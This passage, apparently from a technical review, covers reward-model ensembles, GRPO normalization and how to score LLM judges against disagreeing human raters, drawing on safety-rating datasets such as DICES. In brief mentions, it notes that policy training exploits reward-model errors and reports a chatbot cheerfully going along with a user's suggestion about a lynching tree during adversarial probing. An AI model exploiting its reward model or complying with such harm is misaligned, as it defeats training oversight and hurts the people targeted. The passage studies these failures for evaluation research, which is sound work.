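A developer can apply a similar penalty using several reward models, trained from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. Each answer's reward is then the average of their scores minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If one answer averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and another averages 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0, subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.8 and 1.6, so the first answer gets the higher reward. The penalty is meant to keep the language model from learning to exploit one reward model's mistakes. Training tends to find unusual answers that the reward model overrates, and other reward models would often score these answers differently.

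Disagreement among reward models is different from disagreement among people. If 100,000 people split 60/40 over similar pairs of answers, every reward model in an ensemble will learn a reward gap near 0.41, and the models will barely disagree. The ensemble's spread mostly reflects a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate remains even with unlimited data. An ensemble penalty therefore barely penalizes contested answers. It also misses errors that the models share because they learned from the same raters, such as overrating long answers.

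### Dividing rewards by their spread in GRPO

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The advantage is a z-score, but it uses the spread of rewards among the model's own answers, not the spread of experts' opinions. It resembles the Good Judgment Project's standardized Brier scores more than an error scaled by expert disagreement.

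If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers the model gets right. With eight answers, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Correct, divided | Wrong, divided | Correct, undivided | Wrong, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
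| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

Dividing doubles the advantages on the evenly split prompt and triples them on the other two. At a success rate of 99 percent, it would multiply them by ten.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that reinforcement learning researchers usually standardize advantages over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike, while GRPO uses a different divisor for each question. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes that divisor. It also corrects a second bias: GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers too little.

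A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which was a record for its size at the time. This is little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread, because Liu and colleagues removed both biases at once, and the shorter wrong answers they report are what one would expect from removing the length bias.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable. It also shows that Dr. GRPO is nearly the same as an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The two differ only by a factor of J/(J − 1), where J is the group size, which is the same for every prompt.

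*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, exaggerates the bias when it describes GRPO as giving the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to contested ones. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer does get more weight than any answer in an evenly split group, but the group as a whole gets less. The average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is 0.66 in the group with one wrong answer and 1 in the evenly split group.

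*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a more exact account. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate p, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at 50 percent and rises steeply as p approaches 0 or 100 percent. Raising p from 50 to 60 percent increases the function by 0.20, while raising it from 89 to 99 percent increases it by 0.48. Under Dr. GRPO, both improvements count as 0.10.

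Both methods still push hardest on evenly split prompts, because a success rate near 0 or 100 percent is hard to move. With the division, a prompt with a 99 percent success rate gets a fifth as much push as one at 50 percent, and without the division it gets a twenty-fifth as much.

On this view, the difficulty bias is a choice of objective, since both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt. A developer who needs a very reliable model might reasonably prefer GRPO's weights. The extra weight on very hard prompts matters less than it appears, because if the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer and the model learns nothing from them.

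The division can change where training settles when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diversity, under which the model should keep giving two different answers. With groups of four, training settles at a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained model reached 0.695, close to the second figure. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, the division made no detectable difference with groups of two (an error of 0.508 against 0.491) and slightly increased the error with groups of four (0.207 against 0.181).

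With only two answers, the division always makes the advantages 1 and −1, so they show only which answer has the higher reward. This can undo the benefit of soft labels. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned a reward gap of 0.41 for a contested pair and 4.6 for a pair on which 99 percent of people agree. Without the division, the advantages are about ±0.2 and ±2.3, so training pushes much harder toward the answer that nearly everyone prefers. The division changes both to ±1. The same happens in a larger group if half its answers earn one reward and half the other. A developer who wants training to respect divided votes should drop the division or use one divisor for the whole batch.

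### A direct test of dividing by the raters' spread

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, compared training rewards with and without division by human disagreement. Their task was to predict the average quality rating that people give a photograph. The reward depends on the gap between two images, so the error for images i and j is

z = [(sᵢ − sⱼ) − (μᵢ − μⱼ)] / τ

Here sᵢ is the score the model has just given image i, sⱼ is its average score for image j, and μ is the average human rating. In one of the paper's examples, people rated two images 3.75 and 3.35, and the model gave them 4.00 and 3.60. Both scores are 0.25 too high, but the gap between them is 0.40, the same as in the human ratings, so the error is zero.

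The raw version sets τ to 1, while the scaled version sets it to √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), the combined standard deviation of the raters' scores. Li and colleagues tried each version with two rewards, exp(−|z|) and exp(−z²/2), where z is the model's error divided by τ. If the model misjudges a gap by 0.5 and the raters' standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, the scaled τ is 0.5, and the second reward is 0.61 with scaling and 0.88 without.

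They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 7,046 photographs from the KonIQ-10k dataset and tested it on six datasets, including AI-generated and artificially degraded images. The raw squared version was best, with average correlations with human ratings of 0.831 (Pearson) and 0.810 (Spearman, which uses only ranks). The raw absolute version reached 0.780 and 0.773, and the untrained model 0.696 and 0.690. Scaling didn't consistently help. On KonIQ's own test images, the two scaled versions had rank correlations of 0.922 and 0.923, above the raw absolute version (0.916) but below the raw squared one (0.931).

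Li and colleagues offer four explanations:

- People's ratings vary a lot because tastes and rating habits differ, while a good model should give an image nearly the same score each time.
- Repeated scores from the model may not capture its real uncertainty.
- The spread differs greatly between datasets. It is much larger in two of them (LIVE Challenge and KADID-10k) than in KonIQ, and much smaller in CSIQ. In some datasets people disagree most about images of middling quality, but in others they don't.
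- The correlations reward accurate averages and rankings, and give no credit for knowing which images are contested.

Differences between datasets are a good reason not to pool their raw spreads, since the divisor would partly reflect how each dataset's makers collected and rescaled the ratings. These differences explain less about this experiment, because every version was trained only on KonIQ. The model's own uncertainty is not relevant here, because the scaled reward uses only the raters' spread.

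Two other features of the design may matter more. The reference is an average of many ratings, so dividing by the spread of individual ratings instead of the standard error greatly overstates its noise. The study also trained with GRPO, which divides again by the standard deviation of the rewards for each image. When errors are small and τ is the same for all of an image's comparisons, scaling by τ multiplies the image's reward differences by a constant, which GRPO then cancels. Much of the intended reweighting between clear and contested images may therefore have had no effect on training.

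The differences are also small, and each version appears to have been trained only once. Elsewhere in the study, with groups of six images, sampling eight scores per image instead of six lowered the average Pearson correlation from 0.824 to 0.781. More samples should not obviously hurt, so training may be unstable enough to produce gaps as large as those between the raw and scaled versions.

Other image-quality methods use the model's variability instead of the raters'. *Q-Hawkeye* (2026), for example, weights training updates by the model's uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a ranking method that divides by the spread of the model's sampled scores averaged 0.776 and 0.792, below the raw squared version. That method also used hard labels, so the division may not explain its lower results. A fairer test of dividing by human disagreement would use the standard error of each average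 rating, leave out GRPO's division, and repeat every run several times.

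## When normalization hides failures and when it exposes them

Scaling errors by expert disagreement helps when the model failed on an item that experts found easy, but can mislead when it failed on an item they disputed. Each item falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the experts agreed and whether the model was badly wrong. In this example, the expert spread is 2 where they agreed and 15 where they disagreed. An error of 12 is large enough to matter in use.

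| | Experts agreed (spread 2) | Experts disagreed (spread 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Small error | Raw 2, scaled 1.0 | Raw 2, scaled 0.1 |
| Large error | Raw 12, scaled 6.0 | Raw 12, scaled 0.8 |

When the error is small, both scores are good. If the experts agreed, those scores are accurate unless the experts share an error. If the experts disagreed, the scores are weaker evidence that the model is accurate. With five experts, the standard error of their mean is 6.7, so a model's answer that falls within 2 of that mean is partly due to luck.

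The two scores differ most on large errors. Scaling makes a large error stand out if the experts agreed, because hardly any expert would have given the model's answer, but makes the same error look ordinary if they disagreed. That is reasonable when the reference is only an imprecise opinion. Scaling hides a failure, however, when an outcome shows that the model was wrong, or when an error of 12 is more than the intended use can tolerate.

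Averaging makes this worse. Suppose a test has 50 items on which the experts agreed and 50 on which they disagreed. Models A and B each have an error of 12 on ten items, A where the experts agreed and B where they disagreed. All their other errors, and all of Model C's, are 2.

| | Mean raw error | Mean scaled error | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 1.07 | 10 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 0.63 | 10 |
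| Model C | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0 |

A and B have the same mean raw error, and B and C have nearly the same mean scaled error. An evaluator can tell all three apart by reporting raw errors separately for the two kinds of item.

### Scoring by level of agreement

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommend this kind of separate reporting for LLM judges and other automatic raters. They grouped items by the share of human labels that matched the majority, then compared how well people agreed with one another and how well the model agreed with the human majority within each group. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for Claude 3 Sonnet on 10,000 items from MNLI, a language inference benchmark, with five human labels per item.

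| Labels that match the majority | Share of items | People with one another | Model with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model looks as good as a person, but it does worse than a person on the clear items and appears to do better on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion, since even random labels can look better than people on disputed items. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is 0 percent, while a coin toss is certain to match one of them.

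Breaking down the results by rating can be just as revealing. When Mistral Large judged the coherence of news summaries, its alpha with the median human rating was 0.49. It never gave the lowest rating and almost never gave the highest, although the median human rating was the highest possible for over 24 percent of the summaries.

Elangovan and colleagues also argue that a model that truly approximated the human majority would match it perfectly on the unanimous items, but this standard is too strict. The five people score 1.00 on these items only because the researchers picked items on which all five agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The later chest X-ray study avoided this problem by using different radiologists for the grouping and the comparison.

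### Three software benchmarks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, published in November 2026, adds a fairer human baseline to scoring by level of agreement. It re-examines three benchmarks and the LLM judge that the original researchers found best for each.

| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Best original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java and Python code | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
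| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of Java code | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

The study sorts items into high, partial and low consensus, using rules that depend on the number of raters. A code summary has high consensus if all three raters gave the same rating, partial if two did, and low if all three differed. A commit message has high consensus if all six raters gave the same rating, partial if their ratings differed by at most one point, and low if they differed by two or more.

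Researchers usually compare the judge's agreement with the median rating to the raters' agreement with one another. This favors the judge, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating. The study therefore also holds out each rater in turn and measures that person's agreement with the median of the others. The results below are for ratings of how well a commit message explains why the programmer made a change.

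| Consensus | Messages | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the median | GPT-4 with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| High | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Partial | 115 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Low | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

On the low-consensus messages, GPT-4 appears to lead by 0.24 (before rounding) in the usual comparison, but its lead over a held-out rater is only 0.06, which is not statistically significant. Over all items, the best original judge scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the held-out raters on every criterion in every benchmark, though the readability difference was not significant.

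The study also tested five newer judges: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems in which several agents built on GPT-5.4-mini rate together. On the content adequacy of code summaries, their agreement with the raters' median was 0.46 to 0.59 over all summaries. Grouping the summaries by consensus exposes a failure that the raters' disagreement might otherwise have explained. Where all three raters gave the same rating, the judges still reached only 0.52 to 0.68, about the same as the much older GPT-4-turbo (0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python).

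The size of the failure is less certain. The study reused prompts that the original researchers had written for older models, and stronger models have since replaced the three frontier models it tested. Humans also scored 1.00 on unanimous items because the study selected items on which all the raters agreed. A check on the commit messages held out one rater and used only the other five to determine both the groups and the reference. The held-out rater's agreement on high-consensus messages then fell from 1.00 to 0.76 for the "why" criterion and to 0.93 for how well a message describes the change. GPT-4 was still significantly below both. For readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest items from 0.27 to 0.13, and the shortfall was no longer significant.

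Alpha can also make judges look worse than they are on unanimous items. On the unanimous "why" messages, the newer judges' alphas ranged from −0.33 to 0.30, partly because people gave most of these messages similar ratings. When ratings vary this little, a few mismatches are enough to push alpha toward zero, as with kappa.

### Why selecting contested items creates a lead

The most striking result for a judge came from the code summaries on which all three raters differed. GPT-4-turbo's ratings of content adequacy agreed with the median at an alpha of 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out raters' alphas were close to zero. The difference was 0.43 in both languages and was statistically significant, even though there were only 23 such Java summaries and 68 Python ones.

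The study then replaced the judge with a human rater. It used the disagreement between the other two raters to identify contested summaries, and scored the human rater against those two.

| Lead over the human baseline | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, original comparison | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Human rater in the judge's place | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries as the human rater | 0.26 | 0.30 |

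Each rater took a turn as the judge, and raters can't all be better than one another, so the human lead must come from the method. GPT-4-turbo's smaller lead on the same summaries is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

To see how the method produces a lead, suppose every summary deserves a 3, and raters A, B and C each give it a 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. All the summaries are equally clear and all the raters are equally good.

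1. Over all summaries, any two raters differ by 0.89 points on average.
2. The evaluator keeps only the summaries on which A and B differ, which are two-thirds of the total. Without the cases where they matched, A and B now differ by 1.33 points on average.
3. C's ratings played no part in choosing these summaries, so C still differs from A by 0.89 points on average, and from B by the same amount.
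4. C appears to be 0.44 points closer to A and B than they are to each other. If C is an LLM judge, it seems to beat the humans.

Scoring C against the midpoint of A's and B's ratings adds to the lead, because C is only 0.78 points from the midpoint on average. On the remaining third of the summaries, A and B match exactly but C still differs from them by 0.89 points, so C looks much worse than a human. Grouping items by how much two raters agree can therefore make any other rater look too good on items where they disagree and too bad on items where they agree.

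The remedy is to use some raters to group the items and others to score them. The study had six raters per commit message, so it could assign three to each role in 20 ways. GPT-4's average lead on contested "why" messages then shrank to 0.03. A panel of three raters is too small to split this way, so benchmarks with small panels can't easily support a claim that a model beats people on contested items.

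### Human-Ceiling Agreement

For evaluators who need one number, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It uses three average distances for each item:

- C is the distance between two human ratings.
- D is the distance between the judge's rating and the human ratings.
- R is the distance between a random rating and the human ratings. The random ratings have the same overall distribution as the human ratings in the benchmark, but ignore the item.

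The item's weight is the amount by which people beat random ratings, or zero if they don't:

w = max(0, R − C)

HCA is then the judge's weighted improvement over random ratings, divided by the human raters' improvement:

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A judge that does no better than random ratings scores about 0, and one that is as close to the raters as they are to one another scores 1. The study illustrates this with three items, assuming all five ratings are equally common in the benchmark.

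| Human ratings | C | R | Weight | Judge's rating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

HCA = (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

HCA never divides by the spread of a single item, so a unanimous item can't dominate the result the way it can with scaled errors. A score above 1 is possible but doesn't show better judgment. For example, on the item rated 4, 4 and 3, the judge is closer to the raters than they are to one another only because it gave the middle rating.

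Most judges scored below 1. On the two commit-message criteria, the highest scores were 0.79 and 0.91, from different models. For readability, one multi-agent system reached 1.13, but people's ratings were barely closer to one another than to random ratings, so the benchmark can't rank judges reliably on that criterion.

The drawback of the weighting is that contested items count for little. Half of the commit messages had low consensus on the "why" criterion, but together they received 17 percent of the weight. On the code summaries, low-consensus items received at most 1 percent. Depending on the benchmark and criterion, between 4 and 34 percent of items had no weight at all, so a judge could give them any rating without changing its HCA.

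Giving contested items less weight is sensible if the aim is to rank judges by how well they match human ratings, because contested ratings are poor evidence for that. It is dangerous if errors on contested items do the most harm. Suppose an error on a contested "why" message does ten times as much harm as an error on any other message. Judge X moves one point further from the raters on the contested half, and judge Y does the same on the other half. X does ten times as much additional harm, but its HCA falls only about a fifth as much as Y's (17/83). Multiplying each weight by the stakes would not fully solve this, because zero weights would stay at zero. The study recommends reporting HCA beside the results for each consensus group and keeping people in charge of contested items.

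### Safety ratings

This matters most for safety, because a minority of raters may notice a danger that the others miss. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. A trust-and-safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the labels.

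The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority voted "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4 percent. A benchmark that used the majority vote as its answer key would mark a model wrong on about 119 of the 350 conversations for agreeing with the experts.

HCA would also give many of the worrying conversations little or no weight. For yes-or-no ratings with a large panel, let p be the share of raters who call a conversation unsafe and q the share of unsafe ratings in the whole dataset. Two raters differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a random rating differs from a rater's with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. Subtracting gives

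R − C = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

In DICES-350, q is about 0.35 if the "unsure" ratings are left out.

| Raters who call the conversation unsafe | HCA weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.65 |

The weight is zero when 35 to 50 percent of raters see harm. The majority calls these conversations safe even though an unusually large minority objects, and a judge could call all of them safe without penalty. HCA was tested on software ratings and was not proposed for safety, but any score that gives little weight to disputed items carries a similar risk.

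*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully goes along. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters. The formula gives this conversation about an eighth of the weight of one that everyone calls unsafe. If the whole panel had voted as its White raters did, the weight would have been zero.

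Differences between groups are rarely this large. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race on safety ratings after controlling for other factors, though some combinations of race and gender mattered. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which looks for conflicts between groups of raters, classifies most DICES conversations as unpolarized. But a safety evaluation is meant to find rare failures, so a few conversations like the one about lynching can matter more than the typical one. Omar and colleagues tested judges on DICES-350 and found that the choice of group matters for them too.

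A minority vote for "unsafe" also doesn't always indicate harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) fitted simple rules to each DICES rater's labels to find out what that person treated as unsafe. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the instructions left unclear whether such replies were safe.

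When Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups with the overall majority, they found that most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would catch more harm but also make some groups' misreadings part of the policy. Clarifying the instructions and then collecting new ratings would produce fewer false alarms.

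Experts can also miss harm. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared five raters trained in a safety policy with about 630 people from 30 demographic groups on roughly 1,000 AI-generated images. For 25 percent of the images, most trained raters said "safe" and the larger group said "unsafe". They disagreed most about images with possible bias or stereotypes. An evaluator who trusted the trained raters' agreement would have treated many of the disputed images as clear cases.

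The 25 percent can't be generalized to ordinary images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, which appears to describe the same collection, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) say they favored images on which earlier raters had split. Among equally split images, they favored those submitted as unsafe that most of the trained raters had called safe. The groups differed only modestly. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

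Correcting for noise does not reveal a mismatch between panels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's coherence ratings correlated at 0.57 with the average of three experts and at 0.03 with the average of five crowd workers. Both averages were reliable (0.79 and 0.83), so Spearman's correction raises the first correlation only to 0.64 and leaves the second at 0.03. The crowd workers agreed well with one another, but their ratings, unlike the experts', barely distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries. An evaluator who had only the crowd's ratings would see good agreement among people and conclude that the judge was very poor.

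Many safety researchers still validate a judge with a single comparison. *Chain of Risk* (2026), for example, justifies its two LLM judges by showing that they agreed with three people on 80 examples at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa between judges and people was 0.71 for the models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. That is decent overall agreement, but if a tenth of the examples were contested, those eight would be too few to show how the judges handle such cases.

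Judges may also be weakest where mistakes are serious and hard to see. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had no expert labels and relied on how consistent the judges were.

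Asking more specific questions can make contested items easier to resolve. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared pairs of answers chosen because people disagreed about them. They agreed on the overall verdict only 57.6 percent of the time, but on specific attributes 92.8 percent of the time. Much of the dispute was therefore about how to weigh the attributes. Specific questions don't always help. When LLM judges picked different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 91.5 percent of the time but about factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time.

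### A worked report

Suppose six people and a model rate eight chatbot replies for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). A reply is clear if the first three people's ratings differ by at most one point, and disputed otherwise. The mean of the other three people's ratings is the reference score, and the spread is calculated from the same three ratings.

| Reply | Sorting raters | Reference raters | Model | Raw error | Scaled error |
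|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear) | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 (clear) | 9, 9, 9 | 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 3 (clear) | 5, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 (clear) | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 (disputed) | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 6 (disputed) | 3, 6, 9 | 2, 6, 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 7 (disputed) | 1, 4, 6 | 0, 3, 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 8 (disputed) | 3, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |

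For the human baseline, the evaluator compares each reference rater with the mean of the other two. Comparing the model with the means of those same three pairs gives the same average errors here as comparing it with the mean of all three raters. The evaluator decides in advance that an error of 4 or more is unacceptable.

| | Clear replies | Disputed replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mean raw error | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
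| Held-out rater's mean raw error | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Model's mean scaled error | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Model's errors of 4 or more | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Held-out raters' errors of 4 or more | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 24 |

Over all the replies, the model looks almost as good as a human rater, with an average error of 2.5 against 2.3. On the clear replies, its average error is twice the human rater's, entirely because of reply 2, which the model rated 4 although everyone considered it very harmful. On the disputed replies, the model is slightly closer to the reference than a held-out rater. The selection effect can't explain this, because different people sorted the replies, but four replies are too few to show that the model is better.

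The model's error on reply 6 is as large as its error on reply 2, but scaling reduces it to 1.3, which looks ordinary. The model rated this reply 1, while two of the six raters gave it a 9 or 10. The evaluator should list reply 6 separately and ask those two what harm they saw. If they noticed a real danger, the model failed badly on reply 6 as well, and so did the raters who gave it a 2 or a 3.
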